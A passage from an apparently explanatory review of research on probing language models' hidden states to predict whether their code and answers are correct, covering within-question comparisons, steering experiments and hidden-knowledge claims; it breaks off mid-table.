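| Qwen3-Coder | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Olmo 3.1 (32B) | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

Probes usually predicted correctness better at the end of the code than at the first token. The ten programs for a problem have barely begun to differ by then, so a first-token probe must rely on differences between problems. Those differences are enough for an AUROC of about 0.8 on LiveCodeBench.

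Klassert attributes the lower scores on BigCodeBench to its tasks' dependence on library details and on assumptions the prompt leaves unstated. More elaborate probes brought no consistent gain on either benchmark, whether they joined the hidden states of the first and last tokens or used a neural network to read the whole program token by token. For Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench, Klassert also gave that network only the tokens the model had been most uncertain about, on the theory that mistakes happen there. This worked less well than giving it only the tokens the model had been confident about (0.88 against 0.90).

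Probes trained on one benchmark kept part of their accuracy on the other. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe trained on BigCodeBench scored 0.82 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 0.90 for one trained there. A probe trained on LiveCodeBench scored 0.65 on BigCodeBench, compared with 0.68 for one trained there. Olmo's probe lost more, falling from 0.73 to 0.61. Klassert reports whichever of six probes did best on the test problems in each case, so these figures are somewhat optimistic. Leaving one area of programming, such as cryptography or networking, out of the training data changed no model's AUROC by more than about 0.02, averaged over seven areas.

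Developers also want to know which lines are faulty. To label them, Klassert had a language model repair each failing LiveCodeBench program with as few edits as possible, kept the first repair that passed the tests, and marked the edited lines as faulty. The labels matched the actual bugs in nearly 90% of 100 manually checked examples. This part of the study covered only Qwen3-Coder and GPT-OSS-20B.

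When working and failing programs were pooled, probes distinguished faulty lines from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.76. That is too low for flagging individual lines, because most lines are correct and false alarms outnumber the faults caught. In Qwen3-Coder's programs, 14% of lines were faulty, and the best F1 score, which penalizes both missed faults and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.32.

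The probes were more useful on programs already known to fail. The three lines that the best probe ranked as most suspicious included a faulty one in 81% of Qwen3-Coder's programs, against 59% for three random lines. For GPT-OSS-20B, the figures were 71% and 38%. Random choice scores high for Qwen3-Coder because the repairs changed 42% of the lines in its failing programs, which is too many to locate a bug. The GPT-OSS-20B result is more informative because repairs changed only 17% of the lines in its programs.

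Line length may explain part of the advantage over random choice. The best probe scored each line by its most suspicious token, and a longer line has more tokens that could raise its score and more that a repair could change. Klassert did not compare the probes with a rule based on length or position. In mathematics, Subhnil and colleagues found that a rule based on position alone was hard to beat.

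### Pairs of programs for the same task

An AUROC pooled over many problems doesn't show whether a probe can tell a working program from a failing one for the same task. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues built their method around that comparison. They showed a model a task together with the benchmark's own solution and recorded the hidden state at the last token. They then did the same with a plausible attempt by another language model that had failed the tests, and subtracted:

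d = h_working − h_failing

A single difference reflects everything that distinguishes the two programs. Over many tasks, differences in naming or layout should point in all directions, while the difference in correctness, if the model represents it, should keep pointing the same way. To find a common direction v, the researchers used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the line along which a set of vectors varies most. They then scored each new program by its projection, the distance of its hidden state along v:

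s = h·v / |v|

The method scores several candidate programs for a task and chooses the one with the highest score. Because the model didn't write the candidates, the method tests how it represents code it reads, which may differ from how it represents its own code. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) makes a related distinction and trains one probe to predict whether a program is correct and another to predict whether the model's verdict on the program is correct.

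The test gave four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters a choice between one working program and three failing ones, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The method chose correctly in 50–56% of cases on BigCodeBench and 41–61% on HumanEval, using a direction taken from other tasks in the same benchmark. It beat both the models' stated confidence and the probabilities they gave to the code.

One pair from HumanEval shows the weakness of this design. The task is to add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list, counting from 0. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1, the answer is 12. The failing program checks the odd positions instead and returns 1. The two programs also differ in ways unrelated to the mistake. The working one is a single expression and the failing one is a loop, and they use different variable names and checks for whether a number is odd.

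Some of these differences could be systematic. The correct program was always the benchmark's own solution and the incorrect ones were always written by language models, so a direction that separates the two styles would do well without any information about correctness. The styles do seem to differ, since on BigCodeBench the model gave the highest probability to the correct program only 5–6% of the time, far less often than chance.

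Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues also had each model rank ten of its own programs, so the candidates no longer differed in authorship. On BigCodeBench, the directions that had done best in the four-way choice now did slightly worse than random choice for all four models. For Mistral-7B, the top-ranked program was correct on 1.4% of the tasks, compared with 3.5% for a random pick. Directions taken from a few artificial tasks beat random choice for three of the four models, but by at most about two percentage points. The results on HumanEval were mixed. The top-ranked program was correct 41% of the time for Mistral, compared with 38% for a random one, but only 64% of the time for OpenCoder-8B, compared with 77% for a random one.

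### Pairs that differ only in the fault

Some of the same researchers followed up with *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar et al., 2026). Using the same four models, they first varied how they extracted the direction. They compared PCA with the difference of means, the last token with an average over all tokens of the program, and prompts that mentioned correctness with prompts that did not.

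Using the difference of means instead of PCA was the only choice that generally improved results on both benchmarks. Before applying PCA, the method subtracts the average difference from each difference. If every difference runs from failing to working code, that average is the difference of means, so subtracting it would remove the most consistent part of the signal before PCA is applied.

Whether it was better to read the hidden states at the last token or average them over the program's tokens depended on the benchmark. With a difference-of-means probe and a prompt that did not mention correctness, averaging scored 71–77% on BigCodeBench, compared with 48–54% for the last token. On HumanEval the last token did better, scoring 65–75% compared with 50–64% for averaging. *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection* (2025) learns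 which hidden states to read for each model instead of fixing the choice in advance.

The researchers then built more closely matched pairs of correct and incorrect programs by introducing one small fault into a working solution. They used 20 kinds of edit, such as changing "==" to "!=" or deleting a statement. They kept an altered program, called a mutant, only if it failed the tests, which left 27,928 mutants for BigCodeBench and 4,566 for HumanEval. For a second version of the experiment, a language model rewrote mutants with new names and structure, and the researchers kept the rewrites that still failed in the same way.

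Directions from these pairs ranked the working program above its mutant in 83% of new pairs for BigCodeBench and 72% for HumanEval. The next table shows the results of using them to choose among the original four candidates. The figures all use the difference of means and are averaged over the four models and the ways of reading the hidden states.

| Pairs that supplied the direction | Correct choices on BigCodeBench | Correct choices on HumanEval |
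|---|---|---|
| Same benchmark, solution and independent failure | 57% | 53% |
| MBPP+ (beginners' problems), solution and independent failure | 35% | 44% |
| Same benchmark, solution and mutant | 20% | 48% |
| Same benchmark, solution, mutant and rewritten mutant | 19% | 49% |

Removing the incidental differences, which was meant to sharpen the direction, had little effect on HumanEval and lowered the result on BigCodeBench to 20%, which is below chance. Part of the drop came from using the wrong layer. Selecting the layer on BigCodeBench's own candidates raised the result to 33%. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues conclude that telling a program from a damaged copy of itself is a different task from judging an independent attempt.

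Another possible explanation is that mutations make code look odd, so a direction learned from mutants may partly measure how familiar a program looks to the model. On BigCodeBench, choosing the most familiar program usually gives a wrong one, because the models rarely gave the highest probability of the four to the benchmark's solution. On HumanEval they did so in 21–37% of cases, and directions learned from mutants worked almost as well there as those learned from ordinary pairs. If this explanation is right, much of the 57% on BigCodeBench also came from recognising the style of the benchmark's solutions.

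### Diffusion models and steering

One can rule out oddness by comparing edited programs with each other. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) does this with diffusion language models. These models start from a sequence of blanks and fill it in over several rounds, working on many positions at once instead of writing from left to right. A sign that the program is going wrong might therefore appear while the program can still be changed.

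The researchers built a probe from the difference between the mean hidden states of passing and failing programs, averaging each program's hidden states over the response tokens. They scored the probe by comparing programs written for the same question, so differences in problem difficulty could not raise the score. Across six models, the best layer's AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.81. For one of them, DiffuCoder-7B, they also made small edits to working solutions, such as replacing "<" with "<=", and compared the edited programs that still passed with those that failed. The AUROC was 0.67 on one benchmark and 0.69 on another. This is the best evidence among these studies that hidden states carry some information about whether code works, beyond its style or how unusual it looks, though the signal is modest.

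The probe had little or no advantage over the model's own confidence. On DiffuCoder's programs, the probe scored 0.842, and a measure of how concentrated the model's token probabilities were scored 0.838. On programs by Qwen2.5-Coder, which generates code from left to right, the probe scored 0.677 and the average log-probability of the tokens scored 0.703. The DiffuCoder comparison used only 95 programs for 19 problems. The researchers chose the probe's best layer using the same scores they report, which favours the probe.

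Miglani and colleagues then added random noise to the hidden states. This lowered the probe's AUROC, while the share of DiffuCoder's programs that passed their tests stayed fairly stable. The result leaves open whether the model uses the signal that the probe reads. The noise pushed all the tokens of a program in one random direction, and a different direction for each program, which shifts each program's score by a random amount and scrambles the ranking whether or not the model uses the signal. The researchers also cut attention links, through which tokens draw on one another. This weakened the probe too, but they did not measure its effect on the code.

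Steering is a more direct test. The researchers added the probe's direction to DiffuCoder's hidden states in every round of writing to push the model towards passing programs, or subtracted it to push the model away from them.

| Intervention | Share of programs that passed |
|---|---|
| None | 43% |
| Random directions (average of ten) | 43% |
| Towards passing | 39% |
| Towards failing | 30% |

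A second experiment on 30 tasks had similar results. The model solved 15 tasks without steering, 14 when steered towards passing and 5 when steered towards failing. It also solved 15 when steered towards passing only at positions that were still blank.

Steering in random directions by the same amount did almost no damage, so this direction does affect what the model writes. That doesn't show that the direction controls correctness, because part of the effect is a general breakdown of the code. When steered towards failing, the model wrote only 16 programs that compiled, compared with 26 without steering.

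Miglani and colleagues suggest that "correct" may be too coarse a target, because a single direction averaged over many failures can't supply both the different loop condition that one program needs and the different algorithm that another needs. They also tried a direction optimised to make known solutions more probable, but the model solved only 5 tasks with it. They fitted this direction on only eight solutions, so the result is weak evidence about what a better-trained direction could do.

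*Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) steered a model using sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Steering with these features fixed 4% of programs and corrupted 15%. The paper proposes steering only when a probe predicts an error, which would leave many working programs unchanged.

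### Security flaws

A function like read_note can pass its tests and still be insecure, so probes for security need labels other than test results. Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, trained probes on Python functions from before and after a security fix, covering four kinds of flaw, including the one in read_note. The models reviewed code they had not written.

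Wiryadi tested five models on 147 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities of other kinds, each fixed by a change to a single function. The probe rated the vulnerable function as riskier than its fixed version in 61–67% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. When asked whether the code was vulnerable, the models gave the same verdict on both functions in 72–97% of the pairs.

Much of that failure comes from reducing the model's answer to one word. The probabilities of "yes" and "no" can differ between two functions even when the written verdict is the same. After the models reasoned step by step, these probabilities ranked the vulnerable function higher in 45–58% of the pairs. The probe did better for every model, but the difference was statistically significant for only one of the five.

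A reviewer normally sees one function without a corrected version to compare it with, so a practical detector needs a threshold for flagging a function as flawed. At a fixed threshold, the probes correctly classified 72–77% of functions when tested on kinds of flaws they had been trained on. Wiryadi leaves it to future research to find a threshold that also works for kinds of flaws the probes were not trained on.

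## Telling correct answers from easy questions

A correctness probe can have a high AUROC without any information about the answer. Models make more mistakes on hard questions, so a probe that detects only difficulty will give most wrong answers low scores and most right answers high ones. Most AUROCs reported so far pool answers to different questions, so difficulty could explain part of them.

Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 easy questions right and 30 of 100 hard ones. That makes 120 right answers and 80 wrong ones, or 9,600 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. A probe that gives all easy questions one high score and all hard questions one low score ranks the pairs like this:

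| Pair | Number of pairs | Which answer scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Right on an easy question, wrong on a hard one | 90 × 70 = 6,300 | The right one |
| Both questions equally hard | 90 × 10 + 30 × 70 = 3,000 | Neither |
| Right on a hard question, wrong on an easy one | 30 × 10 = 300 | The wrong one |

Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (6,300 + 1,500) / 9,600 = 0.81. Many published probes do no better.

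Comparing answers to the same question removes the advantage a probe gets from recognizing easy questions. The model answers each question several times, and researchers check whether the probe scores the right answers higher than the wrong ones. A probe that detects only difficulty gives every answer to a question the same score, so its AUROC falls to 0.5.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits the usual AUROC into these two parts:

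pooled AUROC = λ × (AUROC within questions) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between questions)

Here λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers are to the same question. Many studies collect one answer per question, which makes λ zero. Collecting more answers per question raises λ only slightly. If the model in the example answered every question ten times with the same success rates, only 3,000 of 960,000 pairs would come from the same question. Even perfect ranking within questions would then raise the pooled AUROC by less than 0.002.

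To measure the effect of difficulty alone, Bulut predicted whether each of 192,000 DeepSeek-R1 solutions was correct from the success rate of the other solutions to the same problem. This gave an AUROC of 0.873 without using the solution's text. Bulut also rebuilt a published probe that reads the start of a solution. After four tokens, its AUROC was 0.849 when solutions to all problems were pooled, but 0.496, no better than guessing, among solutions to the same problem. Solutions to the same problem may not yet differ after four tokens, but the result shows that the pooled score came from differences between problems rather than between attempts.

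### Probes that read only the question

A probe that reads the hidden state at the end of the question, like the code probe that read only the prompt, can never pass a within-question comparison, but it can still be informative. Some questions are hard for every model, while others are hard for one model because it never learned a particular fact. If hidden states reveal the second kind of difficulty, they contain information that the question's text does not.

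Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues looked for such a signal in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They fitted a direction on trivia questions and applied it unchanged to other kinds of question. For comparison, they trained a classifier on the same labels using a separate OpenAI model's embeddings of the question text, and prompted each of the six models for a confidence percentage. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models.

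| Test questions | Hidden-state direction | Question text | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (as in training) | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
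| GSM8K word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

On trivia, the question's text predicted success better than the hidden states did for five of the six models. The hidden states did better on most other questions, but GSM8K was not the only exception. On arithmetic, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's stated confidence scored 0.91, compared with 0.84 for the direction. On Olympic medals, the text classifier beat the direction for one model.

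The comparison by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues doesn't quite establish their conclusion that the hidden states contain a signal of the model's own competence that the question's text lacks. A text classifier trained on trivia learns which trivia topics are hard, which doesn't help with arithmetic. Another language model's hidden states might have transferred just as well, but the researchers did not test this. Their examples also suggest that a question's score along the direction partly depends on how famous the person is. Among the birth years Mistral 7B got right, those of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest, and most models would know both.

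Some models replied "I don't know" even though the prompt asked for a specific answer. These questions scored lower than those the models answered incorrectly, so Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that the direction also captures confidence. The training labels counted "I don't know" as wrong, which may have contributed to the low scores, but they also counted ordinary mistakes as wrong, and those scored higher.

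The direction transferred to sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?" but not to GSM8K, even though directions fitted on GSM8K itself predicted success there reasonably well. The researchers suggest that recalling a fact and reasoning through a problem involve different signals. The models may also have written out little or no working, which could have contributed to the failure. They solved only 11–44% of the GSM8K problems, which is low for models of their size.

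*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) used a stricter baseline. Many of the study's 784 factual questions are about events after the models' training data ends. A question that mentions 2025 is likely to get a wrong answer, and a classifier can detect the year in the text. Kazei therefore compared each probe with the best of four classifiers, which used the question's words, simple counts, its subject area and a label for its expected difficulty.

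For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best of these classifiers across all questions. It was 3.0 points better on questions from before the cutoff date and 2.5 points worse on the obscure questions in that group. All three differences are within the variation between test folds. This model's hidden states before the answer add little or nothing to what the prompt already shows.

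Llama 3.2 3B gave a very different result on two other question sets, with its probe beating the best prompt classifier by 25 points on PopQA, a set of questions about popular and obscure subjects, and by 21 points on TriviaQA. The gains for Qwen3-1.7B were 4 and 10 points. Llama refused to answer 63% of the PopQA questions, and refusals counted as failures, so the probe might have been detecting upcoming refusals. Without the refusals, the gains were still 21 and 18 points.

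Size doesn't seem to explain the difference, since a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters gained only 6 points on PopQA. Kazei suggests the cause is a stage of Llama 3's training that teaches the model to refuse questions it would confidently get wrong. This is plausible but untested, and the two families differ in many other ways. The baselines were also fairly simple, and a stronger question-based baseline might have narrowed Llama's lead.

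### One model's hidden states against another's

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison missing from the trivia study. The researchers trained several probes to predict which questions Llama-3.1-8B would answer correctly. One was trained on Llama's hidden states, and the others on the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B as they processed the same questions. All used labels showing whether Llama's answers were right. If Llama's hidden states contain information about its own success that the other models' hidden states lack, the probe trained on them should do best. The researchers repeated the test with Qwen and Gemma as the targets, and also tried the hidden states of a text-embedding model.

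The experiments used three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics questions, MATH and GSM1K. GSM1K is a newer set modelled on GSM8K. The probes read the model's activations at the last token of the question, at every fifth layer, and most of the results are averages over these layers.

On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states were generally no better than other models' hidden states at predicting whether its answers were correct. Gemma's own probe predicted its success on factual questions slightly better than the other probes did. But Gemma's hidden states were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other models' success, so they probably represent questions better in general.

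The lack of an advantage could be misleading, because the models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions. Any two of them were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. Even if Qwen's hidden states revealed perfectly whether Qwen knows a fact and contained nothing about Llama, a probe on those states would still predict Llama's success correctly about 80% of the time.

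Ashuach and colleagues also tested the probes on just the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They did not retrain the probes on these questions, because an outside probe could then learn simply to predict the opposite of the other model's result.

On the factual questions where the models disagreed, each model's own probe beat the best outside probe in all nine combinations of model and question set. The researchers put the advantage at about 5%. This is not a five-point gain in AUROC. It is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score:

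gap closed = (own AUROC − best outside AUROC) / (1 − best outside AUROC)

A follow-up that added the much larger Qwen-3-32B as another outside model found AUROC gains of 0.015 to 0.034 for the original three models, and seven of the nine gains were statistically significant. The formula implies that the models' own probes had AUROCs of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions. Using the best layer instead of averaging over layers raised the gains to between 0.03 and 0.08, but the AUROCs were still below 0.6. A model's own probe therefore has a consistent advantage, but it still predicts poorly which of two disagreeing models is right.

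This test also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. On questions that only one of Llama and Qwen gets right, anything in Qwen's hidden states that predicts Qwen's success predicts the wrong result for Llama. Some of the gap may therefore reflect what Qwen's states contain about Qwen rather than what Llama's contain about Llama. Either way, at least one model's hidden states carry information about its own success, which supports the paper's main claim, but the size of the gap doesn't measure how much of that information the target model's states carry.

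Two further results suggest what this information is. The advantage on factual questions first appeared between about a quarter and two fifths of the way through the model's layers and grew from there. Ashuach and colleagues think this reflects the model retrieving facts from memory. They also replaced each question with a sentence that listed only its names and nouns ("This text discusses ..."). Probes on these sentences kept 54–75% of their advantage over guessing on the factual sets. Much of the signal therefore seems to be the model's familiarity with the subject of the question.

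### What the result for mathematics leaves open

On mathematics, the models' own probes had no advantage even where the models disagreed. In the version with Qwen-3-32B, they scored 0.004 to 0.011 below the best outside probe on MATH, averaged over layers. Each pair of the original models disagreed on more than 2,500 problems, so an effect as large as the one found for factual questions should have been visible. Outside probes did clearly better on GSM1K, but each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 of those problems, so that result is less reliable. Non-linear probes showed the same overall pattern.

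This is good evidence against the claim that, before a model starts a mathematics problem, its hidden states contain information about its chances of success that a probe can read and that similar models lack. The probes did predict success on the full test sets from the hidden states, but they used information that the models share.

The result also doesn't cover anything that happens after the model reads the question. The factual answers were at most 32 tokens long, while the solutions to mathematics problems could run to 2,048. By the time a model has read a question, it may already have retrieved a capital city or failed to, but it hasn't yet dropped a minus sign in the twelfth line of a solution. If two equally capable models disagree mainly because of such slips, no probe on the question could predict which will be right.

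Zhang and colleagues probed later hidden states when testing intermediate answers, so their probes' success is compatible with this result, although question difficulty may explain part of that success. Liang and colleagues provide better evidence because they ranked solutions to the same problem, which keeps question difficulty constant. The ranking helped one small model but hardly helped a stronger one.

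### Signals from the question and from the answer

After the model has answered, a probe can use information about the question, the answer or how well the two match. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these sources of information in 12 models on four sets of factual questions. Their probes used hidden states from the answer, such as "Columbia" in reply to "What is the capital of South Carolina?"

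The researchers blocked attention to the key words of the question, here "South Carolina" and "capital", so that later tokens could not use them. They called a case question-anchored if this changed the probe's prediction about the answer, and answer-anchored if it did not.

Two experiments tested the distinction between question-anchored and answer-anchored cases. Replacing the subject of the question with one from another question changed the probe's prediction more often in question-anchored cases. Giving the model the answer without the question barely changed the probe's output in answer-anchored cases, so the probe seems to rely on the answer's own text in those cases.

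Answers in the question-anchored group were more often correct and concerned better-known subjects. Luo and colleagues infer that the signal depends on information flowing from the question to the answer when the model knows a fact, and that it comes from patterns in the answer when the fact is obscure. A simpler possible explanation is that, without the subject of the question, the probe may classify almost any answer as wrong. Its prediction would then change for answers it had classified as correct and stay the same for the rest. The question-anchored group would therefore consist mostly of answers the probe had classified as correct, and these would be correct more often.

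Question difficulty could also explain the answer-anchored cases, where the probe's prediction holds without the question, because an answer can reveal what kind of question it belongs to. An obscure name, for example, usually answers an obscure question. In the question-anchored cases, the probe may be using the match between question and answer or just the difficulty of the question. Blocking the question removes both, so it doesn't show which one the probe uses.

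Using the distinction did improve detection. For Llama-3-8B on PopQA, a single probe had an AUROC of 0.89, a pair of probes specialised for the two groups had 0.92, and adjusting how strongly the answer draws on the question gave 0.94. These figures again pool different questions, and ruling out difficulty as an explanation requires several answers to the same question.

### How answers leak into the input

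Kirin made such a comparison after earlier versions of the study had gone wrong in instructive ways. The study used Ouro-RLTT, a small model that runs the same layers four times for each token. Kirin tried to predict, while the model was still reasoning, whether its final answer would be right.

The early versions read everything before the line marked as the final answer, but many answers to the logic puzzles had already stated the correct conclusion by then. Nearly 90% of the puzzles had at least one such answer. Cutting the text at that line could also remove the reasoning, because the model often wrote an empty "FINAL ANSWER:" line before it began to reason.

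On GSM8K, Kirin had tried to prevent leaks by cutting the text at the first appearance of the correct number. This created another leak, because where the text ended depended on the label the probe was supposed to predict. The text stopped at the correct number if the model reached it, and otherwise continued to the final-answer line.

The token limit described earlier also distorted the labels. On a new set of 600 problems, the original procedure marked 747 of 2,400 answers as wrong when they were right.

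For the new version, Kirin generated fresh logic puzzles and read only the first 48 tokens of each answer, so every text had the same length whether the answer was right or wrong. A program removed answers that had already stated a conclusion within those tokens. Without looking at which answers were right, Kirin chose 48 because it was the longest cutoff tried at which at least three quarters of the training answers had not yet stated a conclusion.

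### Two answers to the same puzzle

On the first set of 599 puzzles, the probe predicted whether the model's final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758. The model's token confidence, meaning the probabilities it gave to the 48 tokens it had written, reached only 0.515. Difficulty accounts for much of this gap, since the number of reasoning steps a puzzle requires and the length of its prompt predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.686 on their own.

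Kirin then fixed the analysis in advance and repeated the test on 1,164 puzzles from the two hardest levels.

| Information used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.530 |
| Token confidence and six features of the puzzle | 0.681 |
| Hidden states | 0.683 |
| All of these together | 0.734 |

The hidden states predicted correctness no better than the baseline with puzzle features. Adding them to that baseline raised the AUROC by 0.053, but the 95% interval ran from −0.006 to 0.109, so it is unclear whether they improve predictions across different puzzles.

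The baseline had an unusual advantage because its six features include which of the three options is correct, which nobody would know for a new puzzle. Kirin included it because the hidden states also contain this information. When the model answered wrongly on the first set, a probe trained to predict which option the model would choose picked the correct option 70% of the time and the model's actual choice 17% of the time. Orgad and colleagues similarly found that a probe can recover a right answer when the model gives a wrong one. However, Kirin's puzzles are artificial and have only three options, and the probe could not tell apart two answers to the same puzzle that ended in different options. It seems to have detected the puzzle's likely answer rather than what the model was about to write.

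The within-question comparison gave clearer evidence of a signal beyond difficulty. In 73 pairs of right and wrong answers by the model to the same puzzle, the correctness probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline. The figure was 71% in a larger analysis of 237 pairs, in which no probe was tested on a puzzle it had been trained on. Forty-eight tokens are apparently enough for a probe to detect something about the attempt itself, unlike the four tokens in Bulut's reconstruction.

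That something may be how soon the model commits to a conclusion. In 78% of the 237 pairs, it did so sooner in the wrong answer than in the right one. The probe ranked 76% of these pairs correctly, but only 52% of the others. It seems to detect early signs that the model will answer quickly, and quick answers to these puzzles are usually wrong. If so, the signal is real but has little to do with knowing whether a conclusion is true. Kirin ran this check after seeing the main result, so this explanation needs a new test.

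The same information is in the text. A simple classifier that counts words and short strings of characters in the prompt and the same 48 tokens ranked 75% of the 73 pairs correctly. DeBERTa, a fine-tuned language model, ranked 72% correctly. This fits the results in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026), where hidden states improved AUROC by only 0.004 and 0.039 on two tasks over a baseline that combined the prompt and output.

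The within-question result has not held in other settings. On GSM8K, the probe ranked 53% of 253 pairs correctly (interval 45% to 61%). On another version of the Ouro model, it ranked 57% of 102 pairs correctly (interval 46% to 67%). Both intervals include 50%, the rate expected from guessing, and both fall below 74%. For the other Ouro version, most of the answers examined contained very little reasoning before the point where the probe read them.

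### Attempts to improve the answers

Kirin tried to improve the model's answers by adding directions to its hidden states. It chose the directions in seven ways, but none brought a consistent improvement. The most direct attempt trained a small add-on to the model by rewarding correct answers. The add-on scored 48% on new tasks, compared with 46% for a random direction and 44% for the unchanged model, but there were only 12 tasks.

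Because Ouro repeats its layers, Kirin could also alter a hidden state partway through the computation and let the altered copy continue. On four tasks, sampling from such copies found a correct answer in 61% of cases, while ordinary sampling with the same number of attempts found one in 75%. Giving extra repetitions to puzzles that a probe marked as hard worked no better than assigning the repetitions at random. Brief training meant to connect a direction to correct answers changed the success rate by less than one percentage point, although a true effect of a few points remains possible.

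These experiments provide little evidence about the signal in the first 48 tokens, because most of them were small and the directions came from older probes. Using a probe to select among finished answers was more successful. When the probe was used to reject 30% of the answers, 92.6% of the rest were correct, compared with 88.4% when simple features such as length and token confidence were used instead. But this probe read everything up to the final-answer line, and that text often included the conclusion. Once four answers to each question were complete, the 48-token probe added nothing measurable to a baseline that used the answers' agreement, length and token confidence, along with the question's features.

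## Whether hidden states hold more than the outputs show

A probe that passes a within-question comparison may still add nothing to what the text shows. In Kirin's study, a classifier that only counted words and short strings did about as well as the probe. Several papers nevertheless claim that hidden states predict correctness better than the model's outputs do. Whether this is true depends largely on which outputs researchers compare the probe with.

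### What "more" can mean

In one sense the claim is trivially true. A model computes its next-token probabilities from the last layer's hidden state, so a perfect reader of that hidden state could never do worse than a reader of the probabilities. Picking one token then throws away most of what the probabilities contain. In another sense the claim is trivially false, because anyone with a copy of the model could recompute its hidden states from the text. What researchers can measure is added value, the gain from giving a probe's score to someone who already has the outputs:

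added value = AUROC(outputs and hidden states) − AUROC(outputs alone)

The result depends on what counts as an output.

| Output | What the probe has to beat |
|---|---|
| The chosen answer | How often that answer is right |
| Token probabilities | The probability of the answer, with the best cutoff for accepting it |
| The model's verdict on its answer | P(True), the probability of "True" when asked whether the answer is right |
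| Many samples | A majority vote, or the share of samples that agree with the answer (an estimate of its answer mass) |
| The text itself | A classifier trained on the question and the answer |

A probe's higher accuracy than the model's chosen answers is, on its own, weak evidence that the hidden states hold more than the outputs show. *Cognitive Dissonance*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a common result in which a model's outputs are about 70% accurate and a probe on its hidden states reaches 75%. The probe could have corrected the model on 10% of the questions and got wrong another 5% that the model had right, so the gap doesn't establish that the model represents the right answer on 5% of the questions but outputs a different one. The probe was also trained on labelled examples, and may have learned only to offset a bias in the model, such as saying "yes"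 too often.

### Right answers that a model rarely gives

Orgad and colleagues did much to make the claim prominent. They compared P(True) and several scores based on token probabilities with probes on the tokens that contain the answer. The table gives the AUROC of the best output score and of the probe for two models. WinoBias tests whether a model can identify the person a pronoun refers to in sentences built around job stereotypes.

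| Questions | Mistral-7B, best output score | Mistral-7B, probe | Llama-3-8B, best output score | Llama-3-8B, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| WinoBias | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Mathematics | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The probe outperformed the token probabilities every time, but it had the advantage of being trained on labelled answers from the same set of questions. On WinoBias, it could therefore learn which kinds of sentence the model gets wrong, whereas token probabilities are not fitted to those labels. When Orgad and colleagues tested probes on datasets not used to train them, most still scored above 0.5 but rarely above the token probabilities. The exceptions were mainly pairs of similar tasks, such as two sets of factual questions.

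The researchers then sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to select one. Accuracy improved on all three sets. The largest gains, 30 to 40 percentage points in some cases, came on questions where the model showed no preference for the right answer. In one group of these questions, the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time and the right answer at least once.

That group makes the probe look especially good, because a majority vote fails there almost by definition and any method that sometimes picks a rarer answer will do better. The experiment compared the probe only with a majority vote, a random pick and the model's default answer. It shows that a probe can beat the most frequent answer, but not whether P(True) could have done the same.

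Orgad and colleagues also trained probes to predict how the 30 answers would be distributed. The probes' AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for recognising questions that produced more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which the model kept repeating one wrong answer. Scattered answers are easy to notice without a probe, by sampling a few times. Hidden states would be most useful for catching repeated errors, which the probes recognised least well.

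### Facts that never appear in a thousand answers

A more careful version of the claim comes from Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They define how well a model knows a fact by how well some score ranks possible answers to a question about it:

K = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs)

K is close to a within-question AUROC, except that a tie counts as a failure. An external score may use only the model's token probabilities, while an internal score may also use its hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by a statistically significant margin.

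Their example is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma 2 9B gave the possible answers these scores:

| Answer | Right? | Probability of the answer | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
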